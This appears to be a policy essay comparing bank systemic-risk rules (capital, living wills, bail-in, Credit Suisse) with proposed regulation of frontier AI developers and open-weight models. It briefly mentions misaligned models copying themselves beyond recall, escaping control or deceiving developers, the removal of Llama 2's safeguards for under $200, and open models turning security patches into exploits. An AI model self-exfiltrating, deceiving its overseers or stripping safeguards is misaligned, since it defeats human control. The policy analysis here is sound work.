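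The losses also fell in an unusual order. Shareholders, who should lose everything first, received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares, while holders of the bank's riskiest bonds (AT1) lost about CHF 16 billion at face value. A court later cancelled the write-down of those bonds, which could cost UBS billions (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025, *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has upheld the government's use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*), but the bond case was still pending in October (Bilanz, 2026, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*).

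The credit lines may be the most useful part of this case for AI developers. Even the bail-in plan included CHF 100 billion of emergency lending, because a bank with plenty of capital still has to pay customers who withdraw their money. Similarly, an AI developer in bankruptcy would need computing power from the first day, even if its lawyers had planned the bankruptcy well.

### What could take the place of capital?

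A bank's capital covers its losses and gives its owners something to lose. Compulsory insurance could in principle do both for an AI developer.

A hypothetical developer worth $100 billion could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before it has finished testing. The early release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 billion. But the owners can't lose more than their $100 billion company, so their expected loss is only $1 billion and they come out ahead by releasing early. If the law made them insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion and they would do better to wait.

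But an insurer would have to know the 1%, which nobody can yet estimate. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would give none of them a reason to be careful. And few insurers could pay out $500 billion.

Developers could share the largest losses through a common fund. American nuclear operators do something like this. Each plant buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute. But there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors. If eight developers each promised up to $10 billion, the fund would cover $80 billion, less than a sixth of the damage in the example.

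Another option is to require developers with higher scores to spend more on safety. Mehta takes this approach, asking for more money, time and independent audits for riskier systems. This could make a disaster less likely. But money already spent on testing can't compensate anyone afterwards, so it does only part of what capital does.

Spending is also easy to relabel. An engineer who teaches a model to follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales, and a developer could count the whole salary as safety spending. If a top-scoring developer had to give outside testers 30 days with each new model before release, that delay would be harder to fake because anyone could check the dates.

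Mendonca and Baily suggest a substitute better suited to outages. Systemically important AI providers would have to show that they have spare systems, that they can switch to them when something breaks, and that customers have a real alternative. Financial firms would face limits on how much they rely on one provider, like the rules that limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower.

Spare data centers protect well against a fire or a software fault. They don't help if the developer goes bankrupt or if a government orders it to withdraw a model, as happened in June, because the same company runs both copies. In those cases, another company has to provide the backup. If developer A in the hypothetical AI industry closed, the other four would have to handle 54% more business. A could pay rivals to keep some capacity free, much as an electricity company pays for reserve power stations, but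 it couldn't make their models suit its customers' software.

Customers therefore have to take some of the precautions themselves. A regulator that could either limit their reliance on any one developer or require tested backups, but not both, should probably require the backups. Suppose a bank divides 20 critical systems equally between two developers. An outage at either one still stops ten systems, and the bank is now exposed to outages at two companies. If it instead keeps all 20 with one developer and has a tested backup for each from another, it can keep working through an outage at either.

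Mendonca and Baily would also require financial firms that use AI in critical work to pass stress tests. The scenarios include the failure of a large cloud company, a regulatory shock to a dominant model and a disruption in the chip supply. The cloud scenario would reveal a backup that runs in the same data centers as the original.

### A living will for an AI developer

Ordinary bankruptcy courts often turn a failed company's lenders into its new owners. Banks need special rules mainly because this process takes months and depositors can withdraw their money in hours. An AI developer's customers have no deposits to withdraw, so a court could take months to handle its bankruptcy, as long as the models kept running.

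A living will should therefore start with money to keep them running. A developer whose customers need 60 days to switch could put 60 days of running costs into a trust that its other creditors can't touch. Sixty days under Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone would cost about $2.5 billion, although some of that computing power may be for training. The developer's cloud contracts would also have to let an administrator take over. Enough engineers would have to stay too, but bonuses to keep them might cost little compared with the computing bill.

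The plan also has to settle who looks after the weights. In a normal bankruptcy, a court might sell them to the highest bidder, which is a bad way to choose the owner of a model that can find flaws in power companies' software. A developer could name acceptable buyers in advance and leave a copy with a custodian. But each extra copy gives thieves another target, so the custodian could hold an encrypted copy while someone else holds the key. A thief would then need to steal both.

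Retiring a model is a milder version of the same problem, and developers already have experience with it. In a living will, a developer could replace today's varying notice periods with a promise, such as a year's notice for any model that runs critical systems. This would cost little compared with a trust fund, since the developer is still in business and can earn money from the old model during the notice period.

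Finally, the plan has to explain how to stop a model that is doing harm, which may conflict with the rest of the plan. The administrator should keep the model available after a bankruptcy, but if someone has tampered with it, the developer may have to switch it off within minutes, without giving hospitals their 60 days. Such customers need a fallback that doesn't depend on the developer, even if it is slower or involves more people.

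Mehta proposes plans for retiring models and for emergency shutdowns, partly because writing them would reveal hidden dependencies. A developer might discover, for example, that the software it uses to detect intruders runs on the model it would have to switch off. Some companies used to promise in their safety policies to pause work under certain conditions. Mehta notes that Anthropic replaced such commitments in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports, and argues that this makes a formal plan more necessary.

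A regulator would have to rehearse the plan as well as read it. FINMA's plan was ready, but the government still preferred a deal that required an emergency decree. If nobody has ever moved a large hospital to another developer's model, a health minister facing the first failure of a developer will probably also look for a way to keep that company in business.

### The independent verifier in the FRONTIER Act

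Bank supervisors watch G-SIBs more closely than other banks. The FRONTIER Act would require developers in its top tier to hire private verifiers to do a similar job.

A verifier would assess the developer continuously, more like a bank supervisor than an auditor who visits once a year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, if the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

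This would deal with misuse and loss of control much better than with dependence. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property. The harm must come from a weapon, from certain crimes that a model commits without real human oversight, or from a model's escape from control. A bankruptcy that left thousands of hospitals without software wouldn't qualify. An emergency order could itself cause such a disruption, and the summary of the bill lists no duty to help customers through a suspension.

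The standard for verifiers is also odd for a systemic rule. They would check whether a model's precautions are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one model brings $200 billion of benefits a year and has an expected catastrophic loss of $20 billion, while another brings $5 billion and has an expected loss of $6 billion. Only the first would pass, even though its expected loss is larger. This test could therefore allow the most risk at the companies that people use most, whereas the Federal Reserve's rule requires more safety from banks that could do more damage.

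The top penalty for breaking the verification rules, $1 million per violation per day, would be a heavier burden for companies with less revenue. A company that just reached the top tier's revenue threshold, $5 billion over three years, would earn about $4.6 million a day, so the fine for one violation would take more than a fifth of its revenue. At OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion, it would take about 0.7%. Violating an emergency order could cost ten times as much, and a willful violation would be a crime.

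### Mehta's tier and the six Basel mechanisms

Mehta has the most complete plan for applying bank rules to AI. A laboratory could enter the proposed tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" because of its capabilities, its computing power or its place in other companies' products. Its safety requirements would grow with its overall footprint, so it couldn't escape them by keeping each model small. In a wider table of mechanisms, Mehta also applies the strictest standards to major providers of computing power.

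| Bank mechanism | Mehta's counterpart for AI | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that rises with risk | More testing and independent audits for riskier systems | Nothing equivalent |
| The G-SIB list | Systemically Important AI Institutions | The EU's class of models with systemic risk comes closest |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | Nothing equivalent |
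| Public disclosure | Published figures on compute, safety tests and incidents | Some EU duties and voluntary company reports |
| Living wills | Plans for retirement and emergency shutdown | Some earlier company promises to pause |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with its own machine learning experts | Institutes in the UK, the US and the EU |

The third row covers a danger that a ranking of companies cannot show. Mehta proposes tracking how fast the designated laboratories' combined compute-at-risk is growing, along with the results of tests of dangerous capabilities and of AI agents. A rapid rise would not automatically tighten the rules, but the regulator would have to publicly explain its decision on whether to tighten them. Bank supervisors use credit growth in a similar way.

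Unlike TLAC, none of the six mechanisms moves losses to creditors. This makes sense for Mehta's proposal, which starts with models that laboratories use internally, because bondholders can't absorb the harm if one of those models escapes. The omission would be a gap in a rule meant to deal with developers' debts.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison breaks down. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can check one figure against the others, but there is no such equation for a model's capabilities.

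No market continuously prices the risk that a laboratory poses, although investors do price some AI companies' risk of default. The cost of insuring lenders against a default by Nvidia, for example, reached a record in 2026, as Stanciuc reports. But that price reflects what lenders might lose, so it could stay low for a rich company with a badly guarded model.

A third difference is that AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to a bank that is running out of cash, but nobody can call back a misaligned model that has copied itself to thousands of computers. AI also changes over weeks or months, while credit booms build over years, so a regulator has less time to think.

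Mehta considers the criticism that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without being so, and make people feel safer than they are. Mehta replies that regulators should treat the measurements as provisional and test them in exercises, such as a simulated theft by an employee. That is a good defense of a voluntary trial, but it would be a poor one for a law that already gave some companies lighter duties based on an untested number.

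### Matching duties to the kind of harm

A regulator could learn from a hypothetical AI score how much a company matters, but not what the company should do about it. In the invented industry, B's customers have the most trouble switching, while C has no customers but perhaps the most dangerous model. Requiring C to fund 60 days of continued service would be wasteful, and requiring only that of B would be inadequate. Each company's duties should depend on the figures behind its score, as in this sketch.

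| Hypothetical duty | Bank tool it resembles | What should trigger it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance or a shared damage fund | Capital | Agents' permissions and dangerous capability | The largest losses would exceed it |
| Long-term debt that can become shares | TLAC | Debts to lenders who couldn't bear the loss | It does nothing for customers |
| Prepaid running costs and tested backups | Emergency lending and living wills | Customers multiplied by switching time | It fails if the model itself is unsafe |
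| Stronger security and a permanent verifier | Supervision | Dangerous capability, even without customers | It depends on the verifier's independence |

### Harm that money can't repair

A critic could fairly say that bank rules are designed for harm that money can repair, and that this is the least worrying kind of harm from AI. Capital can repay a bank's creditors, but payments can't bring back people who died in an engineered epidemic, and no fund would be large enough if a model helped cause the deaths of millions.

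Money still affects what people do beforehand. An owner who could lose $100 billion has a stronger reason to pay for good security than one who could lose $1 billion. But, as the early release example shows, that reason stops growing once the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Beyond that point, the developer needs direct limits on what it may do, such as a requirement to keep a model isolated until outsiders have tested its security. Insurance should supplement those limits, and buying it shouldn't exempt a developer from them.

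The objection is much weaker for bankruptcies and outages. Most of the harm comes from unpaid debts, lost working time and broken services, and spending money in advance can prevent a good part of it.

### Would a high score promise a rescue?

If a government officially names a company as systemically important, lenders may conclude that the government won't let the company fail. That would create the moral hazard that the bank rules were meant to reduce.

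Investors can come to expect a rescue even without an official list of systemically important firms. Schiff (2026) argues in *No AI company is too big to fail* that AI investors may already be counting on a rescue like those of 2008, although no regulator has designated a frontier developer. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *What to do if the AI bubble bursts* points out that Silicon Valley Bank was not on any such list either.

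The evidence from banks is mixed. Their funding costs rose after the reforms, which suggests that investors expected losses instead of a rescue, according to *Too-big-to-fail banks mostly a thing of the past, say regulators*. The FSB (2021) likewise thought that markets found the new rules credible. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, disagreed that the problem was solved and thought the FSB took too narrow a view of capital by neglecting how it lets a bank absorb a loss without hurriedly selling assets. When Credit Suisse later failed, holders of more than CHF 50 billion of bail-in debt kept their claims. Large investors had told the FSB that they expected losses, but after this outcome they may expect fewer next time.

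Together, these cases suggest that a list is most dangerous without other measures. If a regulator only named a developer, lenders would take that as a hint that the government would rescue it, and the government would have no cheaper alternative. A trust that paid for 60 days of service would let the government protect hospitals while shareholders and lenders took their losses.

In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. Such a trust would make those demands easier to refuse than a congressional resolution would.

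This works less well if the whole industry gets into trouble at once. The largest technology companies had nearly $2.4 trillion of AI spending commitments by August, according to Stanciuc. If several developers failed in the same month, customers could lose their backup as well, and lenders could lose money on all of them. A duty that depends on one company's score can't cover that risk, so regulators would also have to limit how much banks and insurers lend to the industry.

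### Costs, entrants and takeovers

Heavy duties can protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.25% for one with $20 billion. The larger company might even welcome the rule, because it would burden smaller competitors more.

Mehta takes this risk seriously and would make requirements proportional to capability, give startups supervised room to experiment, and fund free compliance tools. Duties that rise with a score help here because their cost falls mainly on the leading developers. If a top-scoring developer had to raise its prices to pay for a trust fund, some customers might move to smaller developers, as some American borrowers moved to smaller lenders.

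But designation could also attract customers. A hospital may prefer a developer that has a permanent verifier and 60 days of guaranteed service, and its lawyers may insist on such a developer. A regulator could let smaller developers volunteer for the same checks, with a public subsidy for the first few years, so they could compete for those customers.

Rescues by takeover may entrench large companies more than compliance costs do. The FSB warns that if a big bank buys every failing one, the biggest banks keep getting bigger. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant AI companies could likewise absorb weakened rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. If A bought B in the hypothetical industry, their combined shares would give the merged company a score of 6,100 points out of 10,000. B's living will should therefore provide for dividing its customers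 among several buyers, or for keeping the service running long enough for a smaller bidder to raise the money.

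## Can a ranking of firms follow risk into open weights and downstream products?

A living will helps only if the developer still controls its model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can keep copies, and the developer can't withdraw them, repair them or hand them over to an administrator. A ranking of firms can follow the risk only as far as the companies that host or modify those copies.

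### Why bank regulators score the whole group

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision scores a bank together with its subsidiaries because it wants to know what the bank's failure would do to the world economy. The surcharge applies to the whole group, although a country that hosts a subsidiary can also apply it to that subsidiary.

Scoring the whole group works only if the group's accounts include everything the bank might have to pay for. Before the 2008 crisis, several banks put mortgage bonds and other assets into separate vehicles that they could leave out of their accounts. When investors stopped lending to the vehicles, some banks rescued them. Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back onto its books in December 2007.

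Citigroup could at least take the assets back. A developer can't do that with weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What changes when the weights are public

Developer D in the hypothetical AI industry publishes its weights and earns only 3% of the industry's revenue. The table compares it with a developer that keeps its model on its own servers.

| Event | Closed model | Published weights |
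|---|---|---|
| The developer goes bankrupt | Customers may lose the service | Copies keep working, but updates may stop |
| The developer withdraws the model | Customers have to switch | Copies keep working |
| Someone has tampered with the model | The developer can repair it for everyone | Each user has to replace their own copy |
| Someone uses the model for an attack | The developer can close the account | The developer can't cut off access |

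D's bankruptcy would therefore do less harm than its number of users suggests, but a hidden flaw in its model could do more.

Many people who use a large open model rent it from a hosting company because they don't have the machines to run it. If the host failed, they would lose the service, but they could move to another host with the same weights. That is easier than moving to a different model, because the same model should behave in nearly the same way on the new host.

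D's score depends on how much of this activity the regulator attributes to D. The percentage shares below are hypothetical. The middle row is the version of D in the earlier comparison.

| What the regulator counts | Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Cross-border | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only D's own sales and servers | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 400 |
| Also products built on its weights | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1,100 |
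| Also copies that other companies host | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 1,600 |

With 400 points, D would rank last, behind the laboratory with no customers. The bottom row is the best guide to the damage from a flawed model, but it greatly overstates the damage from D's bankruptcy. A regulator that estimated the damage from these two events separately could use a different count for each.

### Downloads, derived models and hosted use

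Download counts are the easiest figures to find for open models. Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, compared with 418 million times for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). If those three companies were the whole sample, Alibaba's share would be about 82%.

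That figure would be a poor measure of how much anyone depends on Qwen. One company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, while a single download may support a product with a million users. Most downloads are also of models too small for a regulator to worry about. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures, says that among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%.

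Derived models are versions that other people make from an original, for example by training it further or compressing it. Counting them comes closer to measuring interconnectedness, but published counts differ. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team counted more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen, while 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reported Hugging Face's figure as just over 150,000. The team may have included models on other websites. If all other developers together had 300,000 derived models, Qwen's share would be about 50% by the first count and 33% by the second.

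Many derived models also have hardly any users. About 86% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. A developer could easily raise or lower its total by publishing more or fewer near-identical versions.

Hosted use is probably the best of the three measures, because hosting companies usually charge by the amount of text and so have to count it accurately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps.

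Neither platform is typical of the market, and their figures leave out copies run on users' own machines. The amount of text processed is also only a rough guide to importance. A coding agent may process millions of words to fix a minor bug, while a hospital's triage software may need only a few sentences per patient. A regulator could use hosts' figures to choose which open models to examine more closely, then ask hospitals and banks which ones they couldn't work without.

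### How far open models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so the figure of "about three months" applies only around that date.

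The answer also depends on the test.

| What the test measured | Open models covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | The best at each point | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

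The four-month average comes from Epoch AI, which compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also published the October cybersecurity figure, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The summer figure comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The two organizations used different tests, so Barry's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

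Open models may look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on material that resembles the public questions. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released, which would make the real gap longer.

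These figures limit what a ranking of the leaders can do. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a new kind of software flaw in January, and its developer lets only trusted customers use it. If open models are six or seven months behind, anyone could download one with the same ability by August. The restriction would help if software companies used those months to fix the flaws, but it wouldn't keep the ability from criminals for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

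An open model also doesn't have to match the leading models to be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

A regulator should therefore pass what it learns from testing the leaders to the people who will need defenses a few months later. It should also test open models for dangerous abilities before their release, whatever their developers' composite scores, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

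Testing before release is hard for a US regulator to arrange when the leading open developers are in China. But once the weights are public, the regulator can examine them without the developer's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Tests like this come too late to stop a release, but they can still warn defenders.

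### When open weights make a closed developer less important

Open models can also reduce the damage from a closed developer's failure by giving its customers an alternative. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the tester Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points and Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much, 58. Some companies already divide their work between models to save money, as 龙 describes, and use the most expensive ones only for difficult tasks. These companies should find it easier to replace a developer that fails.

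In a survey for Mozilla, half of developers used both open and closed models, while 21% used only closed ones. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames the tools for running open models rather than the models' abilities. A company that has only experimented with an open model is not ready to move its customers to it immediately.

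Suppose developer B has 1,000 customers who would each need 60 days to switch, so its closure would cause 60,000 customer-days of disruption. If 400 of them tested an open model in advance and could then switch in 10 days, the total would fall to 40,000. B's importance by this measure would fall by a third, but its market share would not change because it had kept every customer.

The new supplier may bring a different risk. If most of B's customers chose the same open model as their backup, a flaw in it could affect all of them just after they switched. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. A ban might not remove the copies companies already had, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting those models.

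### Cloud companies and companies that modify models

Cloud companies that resell models are fairly easy to supervise, since the EU and UK have already designated several as critical suppliers. Scoring them together with the developers would be harder. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but doesn't control it, so a rule based on corporate groups would treat them as separate. That is reasonable for assessing the risk of bankruptcy, because either company could fail without the other. But the regulator needs to know which developers' models run in Amazon's data centers to assess the risk of an outage there.

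It also matters whether the cloud company could keep running a model after the developer went bankrupt. If the contract allowed this, customers might notice very little. A living will should settle in advance whether the cloud company could keep running the model and who would repair it.

A company that modifies a model is a harder case, because it may change the model enough to share responsibility for it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that such a company normally becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

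Very few modifications would exceed the limit. A company that continued pretraining DeepSeek's V3 would need almost 5 trillion tokens to do so. A medical software company that trained the model on 1 billion tokens of hospital records would reach about 0.02% of the limit, even if thousands of doctors relied on the result.

The rule sensibly protects small companies from paperwork meant for large developers, but it is a poor test of whether a modification is dangerous. In 2023, for example, researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to be ready to replace a measure, and not just update its threshold, when the technology changes. For modified models, a regulator could instead look at what the model can do and who uses it.

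Modification also makes it unclear whom to score. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Some of these adaptations only compressed a model or prepared it for particular chips. If an American company's version became popular, a regulator might attribute all its users to that company, even though a hidden flaw could come from the Chinese original. It would be better to record both companies and count each user only once in the total.

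### Lending that moved out of banks

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem, because strict rules for banks can move business to lenders with lighter rules. Economists Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru found that non-banks' share of American home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. They attributed roughly 60% of the growth to heavier regulation of banks and 30% to better technology at the non-banks.

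Financial firms other than banks held about 42% of the world's financial assets in 2008 and about half by 2023, according to the Financial Stability Board. This is weaker evidence of the same shift because the figures include pension funds and insurers, whose assets grow when stock prices rise.

A bank's score can follow some of this risk, because non-banks often borrow from banks. If a bank shifts €10 billion of lending from companies to a fund that lends to the same companies, its size score stays the same, but its claims on other financial firms go up. With the end-2024 totals, its final score would rise by about 0.6 points. If the fund's loans go bad, the bank's share of the losses still falls on its books.

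An AI developer has no similar link to the people who run its published weights. It doesn't lend to them and may not know who they are. If heavier duties raised A's and B's prices, and customers moved to copies of D's model on small hosts, A's and B's scores would fall and no other score would have to rise. The industry would be less vulnerable to A's bankruptcy, but more users would be beyond the reach of A's misuse controls. A regulator that followed only the scores might overlook that second effect and count the move as a success.

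### What if dangerous abilities spread?

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that rules for large developers may not be adequate if models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. A second set of rules could cover the companies behind the frontier if there were few enough to manage, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay that low. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty, and they might fail without close cooperation between governments, since people could get the models from other countries.

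They would keep the rules for the leaders even then, since a more capable agent might deceive its developers in new ways or independently do more of the work of making a weapon. They also recommend a huge investment in protecting power grids and other essential systems, probably with the help of frontier models.

That is a convincing reason to keep watching the leaders, and the current gaps support it, since even a few months' warning is useful. But it doesn't justify ranking only them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected the leading companies to build and control most widely used systems, at least for the foreseeable future. The OpenRouter and Vercel figures make that less certain than it seemed in July 2025, although the leaders still dominate some markets.

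Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since a software company with a good security team may gain more from an open model than its attackers do, while a small hospital probably won't.

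### Scoring functions as well as firms

A regulator could also score functions, such as processing payments or running hospital records, by how much each depends on one model or host. Insurance regulators have moved in this direction. In 2022, the Financial Stability Board permanently replaced its list of systemically important insurers with a framework that also monitors risks across the whole industry. One reason was that many insurers can cause trouble by doing the same thing at once, even if none is important alone.

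Suppose 100 hospitals use AI for the same task. Forty buy it from A, 30 run D's weights on their own servers, and 30 use D's weights through E's cloud service.

| Hypothetical event | Hospitals affected |
|---|---|
| A closes suddenly | 40 |
| E's cloud service fails | 30 |
| D closes suddenly | 0 |
| D's model turns out to have a hidden flaw | 60 |

A list of contracts would show 40 hospitals with A, 30 with E and none with D. To see all four results, the regulator would need each hospital to record the original model, the company that modified it and the company that runs it. Some hospitals would have to get this information from their software suppliers, so the law should require the suppliers to provide it.

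Scoring the functions AI is used for could become as burdensome as regulating every use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. They think a small business might have had to write one to advertise a job on social media. A regulator could avoid this burden by limiting the register to a short list of functions whose interruption could quickly endanger lives or stop essential payments.

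Scoring every model separately would be less practical. Qwen alone had more than 170,000 derived models by late November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), and a small change can make a new one. A regulator could instead group models by the original they came from, and separately assess only the versions that a critical function relies on or that have gained a dangerous ability. Criminals won't register their copies, so protection against those copies has to come from testing models before release and fixing the systems criminals might attack.
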